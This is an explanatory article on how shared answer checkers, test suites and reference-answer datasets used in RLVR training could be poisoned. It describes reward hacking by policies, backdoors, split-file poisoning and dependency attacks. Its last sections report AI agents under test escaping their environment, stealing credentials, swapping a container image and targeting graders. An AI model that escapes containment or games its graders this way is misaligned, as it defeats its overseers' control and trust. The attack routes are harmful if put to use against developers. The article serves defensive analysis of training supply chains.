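# Poisoning the Shared Answer Checkers, Test Suites and Reference Answers Used to Train AI Models

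## How do checkers, tests and reference answers decide what a model learns?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a response, the program scores it (usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect), and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use RLVR on models that have already learned to predict text, mainly to improve their mathematics, programming and general reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes it as the basis of most open reasoning models.

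The scoring program needs something to check the model's work against. For a maths problem, an answer checker compares the model's answer with a reference answer stored beside the problem in the dataset. For a programming problem, the model's program has to pass a test suite inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage. Developers rarely build all of this themselves, and many download the same checkers, tests and problem sets. Someone who deliberately altered one of these components (called poisoning in computer security) could therefore influence models they never touched. How much they could influence them depends first of all on how a stored answer or a test changes the model.

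### One maths problem

A dataset might include a problem that asks for the area, in square centimetres, of a rectangle with a perimeter of 14 centimetres and a diagonal of 5 centimetres. The sides are 3 and 4 centimetres, so the area is 12, and the dataset stores "12" as the reference answer.

The training software gives the problem several times to the model being trained, which is usually called the policy. The policy picks its words partly at random, so its responses differ and some reach the wrong number. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper that popularised the method, DeepSeek-AI (2025) sampled 16 responses to each question. A response could run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), almost all of which were the model's working. The accuracy reward depended only on the final answer.

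The checker first has to find the final answer in the response. DeepSeek-AI asked the model to put it in a box, a standard mathematical notation that a program can easily locate. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term RLVR, used a cruder rule for grade-school word problems, taking the last number in the response as the answer. This usually works, but it extracts 4 from "The area is 12, because the sides are 3 and 4". On competition problems, *Tulu 3* found that trying three extraction patterns instead of one could raise a model's reported score by up to 10 points without any change to the model.

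The checker then normalises the answer, which means removing differences that don't affect its meaning, such as those between "12", "12 cm²" and "12" between dollar signs. According to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, Hugging Face's checking library Math-Verify removes typesetting commands and units, repairs malformed roots and fractions, and converts the rest into an expression that SymPy, a computer-algebra program, can handle. It then compares the result with the reference, first as text and then as algebra, so that a + b matches b + a.

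Not every checker is this thorough. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math*, part of a widely used machine-learning framework, calls Math-Verify if the user has installed it. Otherwise it deletes spaces, commas, dollar signs and a few typesetting commands from both answers and checks whether the remaining characters are identical. For the rectangle, both methods give a plain "12" the full reward.

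### One coding problem

Two correct programs can have hardly a line in common, so the training software checks a program by running it rather than comparing it with a stored solution. Suppose the task is to read a list of whole numbers and print the largest. The test suite holds inputs with their expected outputs, such as 8 for the list 3, 8, 5. The software extracts the code from the response, runs it in the sandbox on each input, and gives the reward if every output matches.

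Thinking Machines Lab's *Replicating DeepCoder with Tinker* describes a small public recipe in which the model writes eight programs for each of 128 problems at every training step. All 1,024 programs are run against tests, and the model is updated based on the results. After 190 steps of this training, the share of problems that a small Qwen model solved at the first attempt on a held-out programming benchmark rose from 23.6% to 52.4%.

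Larger coding tasks work the same way. The policy receives a bug report from a real software project and writes a patch, which earns the reward if it passes the project's own tests. The task usually includes a gold patch, the fix that the project's maintainers accepted. People auditing the task can use it as a reference solution, but in ordinary training the reward depends only on the tests.

### From reward to changed model

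A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy problem every response earns it, and there is nothing to learn from the comparison. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind *DeepSeek-R1* and much later work, therefore scores each response against the others in its group. If the policy writes *G* responses to one problem and they earn the rewards *r*₁ to *r*<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of response *i* is

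$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their average. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that response more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Two further terms in the algorithm keep the policy from moving too far at once.

Suppose the policy answers the rectangle problem eight times. Six responses give 12 and two give 14, perhaps because they repeat the perimeter. The rewards are six ones and two zeros, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each response of 12 gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.433, or about +0.58, and each response of 14 gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433, or about −1.73. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the training objective, points out that the exact figures depend on how the software computes the standard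 deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside that calculation gives +0.54 and −1.62, with the signs unchanged.

The size of the reward cancels out of this calculation. *Tulu 3* gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer, and PyTorch's code gives 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. Under GRPO, neither choice would change the figures above, provided that both wrong responses earned the same amount. The advantages depend on which responses the checker accepts and how rare they are. If only one of the eight responses had earned the reward, its advantage would have been about +2.65. The strongest upward pushes therefore go to whatever the checker accepts on hard problems. A lone rejected response in a group of eight gets −2.65, so the strongest downward pushes come on easy problems.

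The formula depends on the rectangle problem only through the rewards, which are based on the reference answer, 12. If the dataset listed 14 instead, the two wrong responses would get the positive advantage.

### False positives and false negatives

A false negative is a correct response that earns no reward. For example, PyTorch's character-by-character fallback would reject 0.5 where the reference is 1/2. Math-Verify is more careful but also rejects some correct answers. Its documentation lists dots among the formatting it cleans up, yet *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) found that two configurations of the library rejected a typeset ½ when a full stop followed it. The paper also found that acceptance rates for mathematically identical answers ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% across four common checker configurations.

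A false positive is a wrong response that earns the reward. A common beginner's version of the program that prints the largest number in a list starts with a "largest so far" of zero and replaces it whenever a bigger number turns up. It correctly prints 8 for the list 3, 8, 5, but for −4, −2, −9 it prints 0, which is not in the list. If every test uses positive numbers, the faulty program passes and earns the same reward as a correct one. Answer checkers can produce false positives too. PyTorch's fallback deletes commas, so it would turn the pair "1, 2" into "12" and accept it as the area of the rectangle.

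GRPO has no way to discount a mistaken verdict. The table shows what a single mistake does to the group of eight.

| Checker's verdicts | Correct 12s that earn the reward | The misjudged response | 14s that earn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | +0.58 | none | −1.73 |
| One correct 12 rejected | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| One wrong 14 accepted | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

In the middle row, the training algorithm pushes the policy away from a correct solution just as strongly as from the wrong ones. In the bottom row, it rewards one response with the answer 14 and heavily penalises another with the same answer. From that comparison, the policy may learn to favour whatever else differs between the two responses, such as phrasing or formatting.

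### Error, hacking and poisoning

A training log typically records responses and rewards. If it shows a reward of 1 for a wrong program, the error could have at least three different causes, which call for different remedies.

The simplest case is accidental error. The person who wrote the tests for the largest-number task never thought of negative numbers, and the policy happened to write the faulty version. Whoever made the problem, the reference or the checker is responsible. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) describes two common forms of this error in mathematics. In one, a problem has several valid answers but the dataset holds only one. In the other, the checker fails to recognize a correct answer written in a different format.

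In reward hacking, the policy itself exploits flaws in the scoring, without any need for an outsider to tamper with it. Training favours any response that earns reward, so these exploits can become a habit. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found examples among patches that had passed their tests and gone into the training data of an open coding agent. One patch made a special case of the exact path that the test checked. Another detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a built-in table.

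Only some accidents grow into hacking. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which affect correct or incorrect responses regardless of content, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response. A random error gives the policy no pattern to learn. But if a checker accepts every answer that contains a certain word, and the policy sometimes uses that word, GRPO will reinforce its use.

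Poisoning is deliberate tampering. Someone might delete the one test that contains negative numbers, change a reference answer, or add a line to the checker so that it accepts a chosen kind of wrong response. They may want to weaken the model or give it a particular hidden behaviour. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) deals with a hidden behaviour called a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. In this case, the backdoor is used to get round the model's refusal of harmful requests.

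Poisoning can be hard to distinguish from reward hacking or an accidental bug. An attacker could plant a flaw that looks like an oversight and leave the policy to discover it. The training log would then look like ordinary reward hacking, and the flaw in the file would look like an ordinary bug. A missing test has the same effect on the advantages whether its author forgot it or an attacker removed it. Telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the training run, such as the test file's edit history, and even that may not establish what the editor intended.

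### Why a program seemed safe, and what it left to trust

Before RLVR, the reward usually came from a second neural network. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains against its predictions. Because these predictions are only approximate, a policy trained for long tends to find responses that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. Partly for this reason, DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks. It still used them for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because training against them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

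Checking answers with a fixed program seemed to avoid the errors of a learned reward model. If the reference answer is 12, the program rejects 14, however persuasive the working. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the absence of reward-model error the key advantage of RLVR, but notes one remaining failure, in which incorrect solutions pass verification. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that went further and argued that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

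This argument is partly right, because a checker that compares numbers is much harder to fool than a neural network, and its rules do not shift as the model trains. But the argument covers only what the policy can do to a sound checker with sound references. It does not cover a checker that was wrong from the start or one that a person changes, and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* version also leaves out correct answers that receive no reward. Zhu and Kang point out that an accurate reward needs both a correct reference and a reliable test of equivalence. They regard faults in the test as engineering problems that developers can often fix, and wrong references as the lasting problem.

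Gupta and Joshi make finer distinctions, identifying four points at which errors enter. One is the reference answer, where a single wrong or incomplete entry misdirects the reward for that problem every time it comes up. Another is extraction and configuration. Even when the reference is correct and the comparison is sound, a response that gives the answer as 12 can still fail because the software extracted the 4 at the end of the sentence. Extraction and configuration settings apply to every problem checked with them.

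The third point is the checker or test suite. A checker's rules, like its settings, apply across a whole dataset, but a test suite normally belongs to one task, so a missing test harms only that task.

The last is the machine on which all this runs. Gupta and Joshi consider a policy with enough access to alter the checker or its surroundings, for instance by writing a program that overwrites the tests used to grade it. The machine can also affect rewards without any tampering. If Math-Verify is missing or raises an error on an unusual answer, PyTorch's code switches to plain character comparison without recording the switch, so the same response to the same problem can earn different rewards on two computers. For the sandbox, Thinking Machines Lab's default setup has the user start a ready-made SandboxFusion image, and whoever controls that image can control the results it returns.

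## Which checkers, test suites and answer sets do many models share?

A small team can now download almost everything needed to compute a reward: problems and their answers, a checker, a sandbox, and a training framework that connects them. Large companies publish many of these parts and copy others from their competitors. The copying is easiest to trace in mathematics, because researchers there usually name the problem set and checker they used, and many publish their code.

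### Answer checkers

The checker in many of these accounts is Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, and some of its rules have more to do with training than with mathematics. If the reference is the interval (1, 2) and the model answers 1 < x < 2, the library rejects the answer, although the two mean the same thing. According to the documentation, a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn the reward by copying it out unsolved. The documentation also advises developers who use the library for rewards to switch off its repair of malformed fractions and roots, so that badly typeset answers earn no reward. Every model trained with these settings picks up Hugging Face's preferences about notation along with the mathematics.

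Two teams that both report using Math-Verify may still have run different checkers. The library offers several extraction settings and supports three versions of ANTLR4, the software that parses typeset formulas. Xin fixed one version for the audit because behaviour differs between them. The code has also changed. *HuggingFace library for verifying mathematical answers* (Hynek Kydlíček, 2025) lists 17 releases between 21 January 2025 and 10 January 2026, 15 of them in the first six weeks.

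The Prime checker comes from PRIME, a 2025 research project on training reasoning models. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) adopted the checker's rule and describes it as accepting an answer that matches the reference as text after normalisation, equals it as a number, or differs from it by an expression that SymPy simplifies to zero. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the checker in *TinyV* as widely used in training frameworks such as verl.

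verl is an open-source framework from ByteDance that runs the whole training loop, from sampling responses to updating the model. Unless the user supplies a scoring function, verl applies its own, and the newer documentation in verl's *Reward Loop* keeps that rule. An altered copy of the scoring code, which JackyChunKit, in *upload_model / __init__.py*, posted on Hugging Face, shows how the choice works. The function reads the name of the dataset attached to each problem. Problems from NuminaMath go to the Prime checker, while those from DAPO and the AIME competition go to a checker written for DAPO. GSM8K and MATH each have their own. An unfamiliar name stops the program with an error. A comment in the file recommends Math-Verify for better accuracy, but the user has to install it and switch it on. Plenty of teams therefore use a checker that they never really chose. *Small Generalizable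 Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026), for example, followed verl's default configuration for its rewards.

Frameworks also copy checkers as source code. The header of NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* credits verl's DAPO checker, and its copyright lines name NVIDIA, ByteDance, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. The program deletes certain words from both answers before comparing them. These include sensible entries such as "dollars" and "degrees", but also "sue" and "childrentickets", which look like leftovers from repeated copying. Like PyTorch's fallback, the program turns "1, 2" into 12. Oumi, another training platform, made its GSM8K checker by slightly modifying verl's file.

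An older family of checkers descends from the evaluation code of DeepSeek-Math, a maths model from 2024. The version that Xin audited puts both answers into a standard form and compares the characters, without doing any algebra. A Hugging Face user, hjkim00, posted a grader whose header lists DeepSeek-Math, OpenAI's PRM800K, and Microsoft's CRITIC and ToRA as sources.

Most of the other checkers, including Math-Verify and the Prime checker, ultimately rely on SymPy. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) scored answers to its training problems with a SymPy match adopted from the work that introduced MATH. A reference checker in Xin's audit first looks for an exact text match, then checks whether the numbers agree to within one part in 10,000, then uses SymPy. A team that adds a second checker as a safeguard may therefore run the same algebra code twice.

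### Published checker models

Rule-based checkers reject many correct answers, so some developers back them up with a language model that judges whether two answers agree. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect (no relation to the Prime checker) did this for its own reasoning model. Math-Verify judged every maths response first, then CompassVerifier-7B, a published checker model, reviewed the responses that Math-Verify had marked wrong. Xu and colleagues built a smaller model, TinyV, to review answers that the Prime checker rejects. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used a second program instead of a model, and gave the reward if either Math-Verify or the checker from the DeepScaleR project accepted the answer.

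In all three arrangements, the second checker can turn a rejection into a reward but not the reverse. This recovers correct answers that the first checker missed, but it also adds the second checker's false positives to the first's. A checker model is also harder to inspect. A developer can read Math-Verify's rules line by line, whereas CompassVerifier-7B's judgements depend on about seven billion numerical parameters. It is unclear how many teams rely on such models, though INTELLECT-3 is one definite case.

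### Problem sets

The many public sets of maths problems draw on far fewer original sources. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced the origins of about 1.45 million problems from 13 RLVR datasets and the collections those were built on. They first looked for identical wording, then used software that compares meaning to find reworded copies, and judged those matches by hand. More than 99.7% of the problems came from 20 original sources. Two of the 20, Chinese school exercises and olympiad problems, supplied 44% of the total.

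The table describes nine sets that researchers train on, most of them mathematical.

| Set | What it contains | What its compilers did |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Commissioned new problems and answers |
| MATH | Competition problems at five levels of difficulty | Collected problems with worked solutions |
| NuminaMath-CoT | 859,000 school, olympiad, forum and synthetic problems | Merged many existing collections |
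| Big-Math | More than 250,000 problems | Merged existing sets and reworded some questions |
| DeepScaleR | 40,315 competition-level problems | Merged AIME, AMC, Omni-MATH and STILL |
| DAPO-Math-17k | About 17,000 problems from competition pages and the web | Reworked questions so that every answer is a whole number |
| SimpleRL | Problems from GSM8K and MATH | Selected them by difficulty |
| WebInstruct-Verified | Questions from web pages, including science | Refined the web content into questions with answers |
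| GURU | Mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks | Built the maths part from Skywork-OR1, DAPO and DeepScaleR |

Researchers often combine these sets. *Backdoors in RLVR* took maths problems from SimpleRL, science questions from WebInstruct-Verified and programming tasks from GURU, then trained on them with verl. Some teams are more selective. GURU's makers left out Big-Math because they found that its quality was inconsistent and that it had too many duplicates.

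Some answer sets are harder for a person to check than others. According to *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), DeepScaleR stores one final answer per problem, and the worked solution can be short or missing. Without a solution, a person can check the answer only by finding the original source or solving the problem again.

The tracing has limits. Huang and colleagues attribute only 5,294 problems to DAPO itself, which implies that roughly two-thirds of that set's 17,000 problems match material found elsewhere. A match doesn't prove that one team copied another, because two teams that scrape the same forum will collect the same problems. The study also traces questions rather than answers. Its quality score is higher for datasets whose problems have the same answer wherever they occur, which would help expose conflicting references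 but not a mistake that every set had copied.

### From a competition page to INTELLECT-3

*AIPO* (2026) traces the math problems in DAPO-Math-17k to competition websites and Art of Problem Solving, a site for people who enjoy competition mathematics. *DAPO* (2025) gathered the questions and answers by web scraping and manual annotation. At that point, the reference answers were copied from answers that others had published.

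The team then replaced many of those answers. Whole numbers are easy for a program to compare, so the team had a language model rewrite questions whose answers took other forms. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c, so (3 + √5)/2 would become 10. This reduces the algebra the checker has to do, but the new reference answer doesn't appear on any competition page. To verify it, someone has to confirm that the rewritten question still makes sense and then redo the sum. The section of *DAPO* on the conversion doesn't mention a separate check of the results.

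The team then published the set on Hugging Face. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) points out that the file repeats its questions many times to suit an old version of verl. Some later users therefore had to remove the duplicates before training.

Prime Intellect combined problems from four public datasets, DAPO, Skywork-OR1, AceReason-Math and ORZ-Hard, to make a set of 21,200 maths problems for INTELLECT-3. A smaller model attempted each problem eight times so that the team could rate its difficulty. These ratings can't show whether a reference answer is correct, because few attempts, if any, match the stored answer when the reference is wrong or when the problem is very hard. The team describes no independent test of the references in its account of the maths data. The answers that set INTELLECT-3's rewards therefore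 seem to have been copied from upstream sources, where they were created or transcribed. CompassVerifier's second check didn't test the references either, since it compared responses with those same references.

Other users of DAPO treated the answers in much the same way. GURU's makers traced where their problems came from, standardised the formats and removed duplicates, but none of these steps corrects a wrong answer. *ReDiPPO* (2026) let the model try each problem eight times and discarded the ones it always solved. It kept the ones the model never solved, and problems with wrong reference answers would tend to be among them.

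Later datasets can also inherit an edit made to an intermediate one. NuminaMath-CoT contains many multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes get right by guessing. These were rewritten as open-ended questions for Eurus-2-RL-Data, a set of 481,000 problems, with actual answers replacing letters such as "B". Huang and colleagues found that many later datasets inherited the rewritten versions. They also tested this kind of conversion on problems from two American competitions, and it raised a small model's average score from 15.0 to 16.4. Later compilers got the benefit of the edit without repeating the work, and they would have inherited a harmful edit the same way.

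### Software tasks, sandboxes and hubs

In programming, models share tasks that come bundled with tests. verl's scoring code uses the same tester for four public collections of competition-style problems: CodeContests, APPS, Codeforces and TACO. *Scaling Up RL* trained a model on 24,000 public problems of this kind and rewarded each program according to the fraction of tests it passed.

Repair tasks on whole software projects come from a few public collections, which obtain their gold patches in different ways. SWE-smith inserts a bug into a working project, so the gold patch reverses that change, and a language model writes the bug report. R2E-Gym uses developers' real changes from a project's history as gold patches. SWE-Gym, an earlier collection, draws on real bug reports from Python projects.

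Rajan names models that depend on two of these collections. Researchers fine-tuned SWE-agent-LM-32B on 5,016 records of a coding agent solving SWE-smith tasks, and R2EGym-32B on 3,231 records from R2E-Gym. Both models learned by imitating the records rather than by reinforcement learning, but the tests still mattered. Researchers included SWE-smith's records in the training set because their patches had passed the tests, which is how the special-cased patches that Rajan found got in.

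Many of these programs run in SandboxFusion, the sandbox in Thinking Machines Lab's recipe. verl has an optional setting for the address of a SandboxFusion server, and sends code there for scoring. A code-reward script with a ByteDance copyright line has the same setting. Teams that use SandboxFusion run the same software, but not necessarily on the same server.

Public hubs distribute environments, each a set of tasks packaged with the code that runs and scores them. Prime Intellect runs one such hub, the Environments Hub, and trained and evaluated INTELLECT-3 using open-source environments that contributors had put there. Hugging Face similarly distributes datasets, and all 13 RLVR sets in Huang and colleagues' inventory have addresses there.

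### How much reuse can anyone measure?

Download counts are the most obvious measure of how widely a checker is used, but one of the least reliable. DepScope's *math-verify*, a page from a service that rates software packages, lists 1,478,457 weekly downloads for version 0.9.0 of Math-Verify. A second copy of the page lists 380,482 for the same version. DepScope's *math_verify*, which covers the same package under another spelling, lists 2,278,808. The highest figure is about six times the lowest, and none of the three has a clear date of its own.

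Even a reliable download count would be hard to interpret. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* shows how to separate downloads made with pip, the standard installer, from the rest, but that kind of filter can't distinguish a training run from an automated test that reinstalls the package whenever someone edits a project. A single developer's machines can produce thousands of downloads without training a model. Download counts also miss copied code. NVIDIA adapted verl's checker and made it part of its own framework, whose users don't add to verl's download figures.

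Counts from GitHub, where developers publish the code, have similar gaps. An Ecosyste.ms snapshot of Math-Verify recorded 904 stars (a form of bookmark) and 42 forks (copies made through the site). Neither number measures how many projects call the library. Some frameworks, such as PyTorch's, include Math-Verify only as an option, and *rule verifier*, a file from the MindSpeed-RL framework, lists a Math-Verify reward as one of ten choices.

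Papers give firmer dates for when these datasets were used. DAPO-Math-17k came out in March 2025, and researchers were still training on it more than a year later in *AIPO* (May 2026), *ReDiPPO* (July 2026) and *LoGRA* (October 2026). DeepScaleR appears in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models* (February 2026) and *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (June 2026). NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.data.datasets.response_datasets.dapo_math* includes a ready-made loader that makes DAPO easier to reuse.

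These papers show that reuse continued, but they are examples rather than a full count, and they leave out everyone who trained a model without publishing. A model may also be trained on only part of a dataset. *LoGRA* read through DAPO in file order and stopped at 7,500 distinct questions, so anything further down the file had no effect on that model. Even less is known about the checker because, according to Xin, authors almost never report its configuration.

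### Closed laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full sets of problems and checkers used to train their main models. Companies like these build training environments and buy others from specialist suppliers, usually without disclosing what the environments contain. Xin's audit covers only open implementations, and the lineage study covers public datasets.

A private training environment can still have public parts. A supplier who writes new maths problems has little reason to write a new algebra system as well, and a laboratory could easily mix MATH or GSM8K into its own data. ByteDance develops verl and also trains closed models, so some overlap is plausible, though the public code does not show which checkers those models were trained with. Rajan cites OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two public sets of software tasks, but these are benchmarks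 for testing finished models, so the audits are not evidence about training data. Outsiders have no list of components that would show whether a flaw in Math-Verify or DAPO-Math-17k would reach ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

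## How could an attacker alter a shared component?

An attacker who poisons a shared component doesn't have to break into the machines where a model is trained, because the developer will download the altered component and run it there. The attacker also doesn't need to know much about the model. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using websites and software tools. The attacker in that study knows the format of the training data and which actions the agent can take, but has no access to the model's parameters or the details of the training run. Anyone can learn the equivalent about Math-Verify or DAPO-Math-17k by reading the public files.

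Whether a developer receives an alteration depends partly on how they download the component. A developer who asks for a package or dataset by name alone usually gets the latest version. A developer can also "pin" a specific version and keep using it after newer ones appear. Pinning keeps out later alterations, but if an attacker had already altered the pinned version, the developer will keep using it even after a repaired version is released.

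Pinning a package also doesn't pin the other packages it depends on. A team that fixes Math-Verify at version 0.9.0 could still receive a new release of SymPy, which does the algebra, the next time it sets up a machine. Copied code behaves like a pinned version. NVIDIA's adapted copy of verl's checker won't change when verl's does, so it receives neither harmful changes nor fixes from the original.

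The table lists the main routes, roughly from the least access to the most.

| Access the attacker has | What they can change | Who receives the change | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account, used to publish a new problem set | Every problem, answer and label in that set | Developers who choose the set, and compilers who merge it into theirs | Comparison with the original sources |
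| A chance to contribute to an existing set | The contributed entries | Users of versions that include those entries | Contribution records, or a different answer to the same problem elsewhere |
| A maintainer's approval for an edit to a checker | Verdicts on any problem the checker handles | Users of later versions | The public edit history |
| Control of a package that the checker needs | The checker, and often anything else on the machine | Users whose copy of that package updates, even if their checker is fixed | An unexpected release, or a package that differs from its public source code |
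| A maintainer's account | Whatever that maintainer can publish | Mostly users of the latest version | A release or edit that the maintainer doesn't recognise |
| Control of the hosting platform | Any file on it, possibly including old versions | Possibly users of latest and fixed versions alike | A mismatch with copies or fingerprints kept elsewhere |
| A job at a developer or data supplier | Private problems, tests and checkers | That developer, or the supplier's customers | Internal logs and reviews |

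Intruders have reached a PyTorch dependency, Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's research infrastructure. None of these incidents is a confirmed poisoning of a reward checker or a set of reference answers.

### Problems and answers

Anyone can publish a problem set, but an attacker also has to persuade people to use it. One way is to offer an improved copy of a set they already like. People want such copies. For example, a version of DAPO-Math-17k without its repeated questions saves users some work. A copy that also had a few hundred altered answers would save them the same work.

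*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) analyses a similar scheme. The attacker takes a genuine model, alters the small text files that come with it and re-uploads the bundle, which other developers mistake for the official release. The altered files affect what a finished model displays, so the experiments don't bear directly on training. But the paper is still relevant to answer checkers, which consist of scripts and settings, because it points out that developers often sign model files or record a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) but protect scripts, templates and settings much less.

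An attacker can try to reach the users of an existing set by getting entries into it or into the sources its compilers use. Boisvert and colleagues tested a version of the second approach, which they call environment poisoning. Their attacker controls some of the web pages or tools that a data-collecting agent encounters, but never touches the training data. The agent's resulting actions go into a dataset for other models to imitate. In one experiment this produced 200 poisoned records among about 4,000, and in another 1,242 among about 54,000.

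Those records were demonstrations rather than problems with rewards, but scraped problem sets have the same weakness. DAPO's reference answers came from competition websites. Anyone able to edit one of those pages before it was scraped could have changed a reference answer without editing the dataset, so the dataset's edit history would show nothing unusual. To catch the change, someone would have to find another copy of the competition's answers or solve the problem.

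An attacker who controls a dataset can also influence which code checks the answers. By default, verl chooses a problem's checker based partly on its dataset label. A malicious contributor to Prime Intellect's Environments Hub would have more influence, controlling the problem, the answer and the verdict for everyone who trained on their environment.

### Checkers and the packages beneath them

A malicious edit to a public checker could go unnoticed, even though a maintainer has to approve it and anyone can read it afterwards. Checkers are full of special cases that make little sense out of context. For example, NVIDIA's list of words to delete includes "childrentickets", and another odd entry would hardly stand out.

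An attacker can also split the harmful part between two files. Arif and colleagues built an example in which a script alters a model's output only when a hidden marker in the script and values in a separate settings file both match. They tried it with fifteen deployed models. Simpler versions that used only one file were easy to detect, but the combined version was much harder to find by inspecting either file alone. A checker and its configuration are a similar pair. A reviewer who reads the checker's code may never see the settings a team used, because papers rarely report them.

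Some attackers may find it easier to alter a package that the checker depends on than the checker itself. The package's code normally runs with the same permissions as the rest of the program, so it could change a verdict, a stored answer or the training software.

In December 2022, an attacker's package took the place of one of PyTorch's dependencies. Arif and colleagues cite the incident as a compromise that allowed the theft of SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers. The package reached people who had installed PyTorch's experimental nightly builds, but not users of the stable release. The incident shows that an outsider could run code on the machines of people who build models. The attacker used this access to steal information, and the incident is not evidence that anyone has tampered with training.

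The same paper mentions xz-utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, as an example of how one altered dependency can affect thousands of other systems. The attacker spent about two years earning trust within the project and became a maintainer before releasing the altered versions in early 2024. An engineer discovered the change after noticing that remote logins had slowed slightly.

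A poisoned checker might not have any such side effect. If it wrongly accepted one response in a thousand, training would run at its usual speed and the average reward would barely change. The project's release list might give some warning, depending on how often it publishes. An extra release of Math-Verify would have looked routine in the first six weeks, when releases were frequent, but rather odd in the quieter months afterward.

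### Accounts and hosting platforms

An attacker who has a maintainer's password or access token can publish under a name that people already trust, without needing a reviewer's approval. But PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, doesn't let anyone overwrite a published file, so altered code normally has to go out as a new version. Developers who stay on a fixed version wouldn't receive it. An attacker who controlled the platform itself might be able to alter an old version and hide the change, because the platform stores both the old versions and the records that would show an edit.

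Intruders gained some of both kinds of access in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts DAPO-Math-17k and many other problem sets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It was firmer about its own software, saying it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean.

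The difference in wording matters for training data. A company can compare its own packages with its records of what it built. But users upload and edit the public datasets, often for good reasons, so there may be no authoritative copy of a reference answer to compare with. For those files, a platform may be able to say little more than that it found no evidence of tampering.

Hugging Face published its statement on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own agents. In a technical report the following month, OpenAI said the agents had obtained 14 user credentials with write access to the platform. They also modified one of Hugging Face's private source-code repositories and opened a draft request to merge the change, but nobody merged or released it. The agents did write to public datasets, which OpenAI said they used to store stolen data and pass instructions.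 OpenAI did not mention any altered problems or answers.

The incident is therefore good evidence that an intruder can get the access needed to alter a shared dataset. Evidence from both companies indicates that these intruders had a different aim, and OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to agents looking for solutions to the tests they had been given.

### Inside a developer or supplier

An employee of an AI company could change a private checker or answer set without leaving a public trace. A supplier of private training data has similar power over its customers. Boisvert and colleagues also tested an attacker who poses as a data provider and mixes a few poisoned records into ordinary ones. Those few records were enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when a chosen trigger appeared. The agent again learned by imitation, so the figure can't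 be applied to altered rewards. Unlike DAPO's users, a customer who buys private problems may have no public copy to compare them with.

OpenAI's agents gained some of the access an insider would have. On 9 July, one of them replaced a cybersecurity benchmark's trusted container image, the ready-made package from which a sandbox starts, in a software store inside the company. The replacement kept the original's name, so any later test that requested the image by name could have started the agent's version. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other job had downloaded or run the replacement.

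The agent was trying to complete its own hacking task and had no apparent interest in what another model would learn. Its method is still relevant to training because the same store supplied software to both training runs and evaluations. An attacker who replaced the image for a coding sandbox in this way could control the test results that determine the reward. This would affect people inside the company whose jobs fetched the image after the change, but not a public copy of the same sandbox.

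Agents also targeted the automated systems that OpenAI used to grade its models. According to the company's account, which Insurance Journal covered in August in *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), this activity took place on 19 July and did not affect the records that those systems reviewed.

A model that has read a grader's code can shape its own responses to suit it, but altering the code could also affect other models' scores. The systems targeted on 19 July were for evaluations, which measure a model and do not normally train it.

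Knowing the public version of a grader may not help much. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that read the public code for ExploitGym, the benchmark they were attempting, and concluded that they had to find the answer by the intended method. Many already had the answer, but they kept attacking Hugging Face, in some cases for days, to satisfy a requirement that OpenAI's internal grader didn't check. Similarly, an outsider who alters a public checker may not affect a company that runs its own version.

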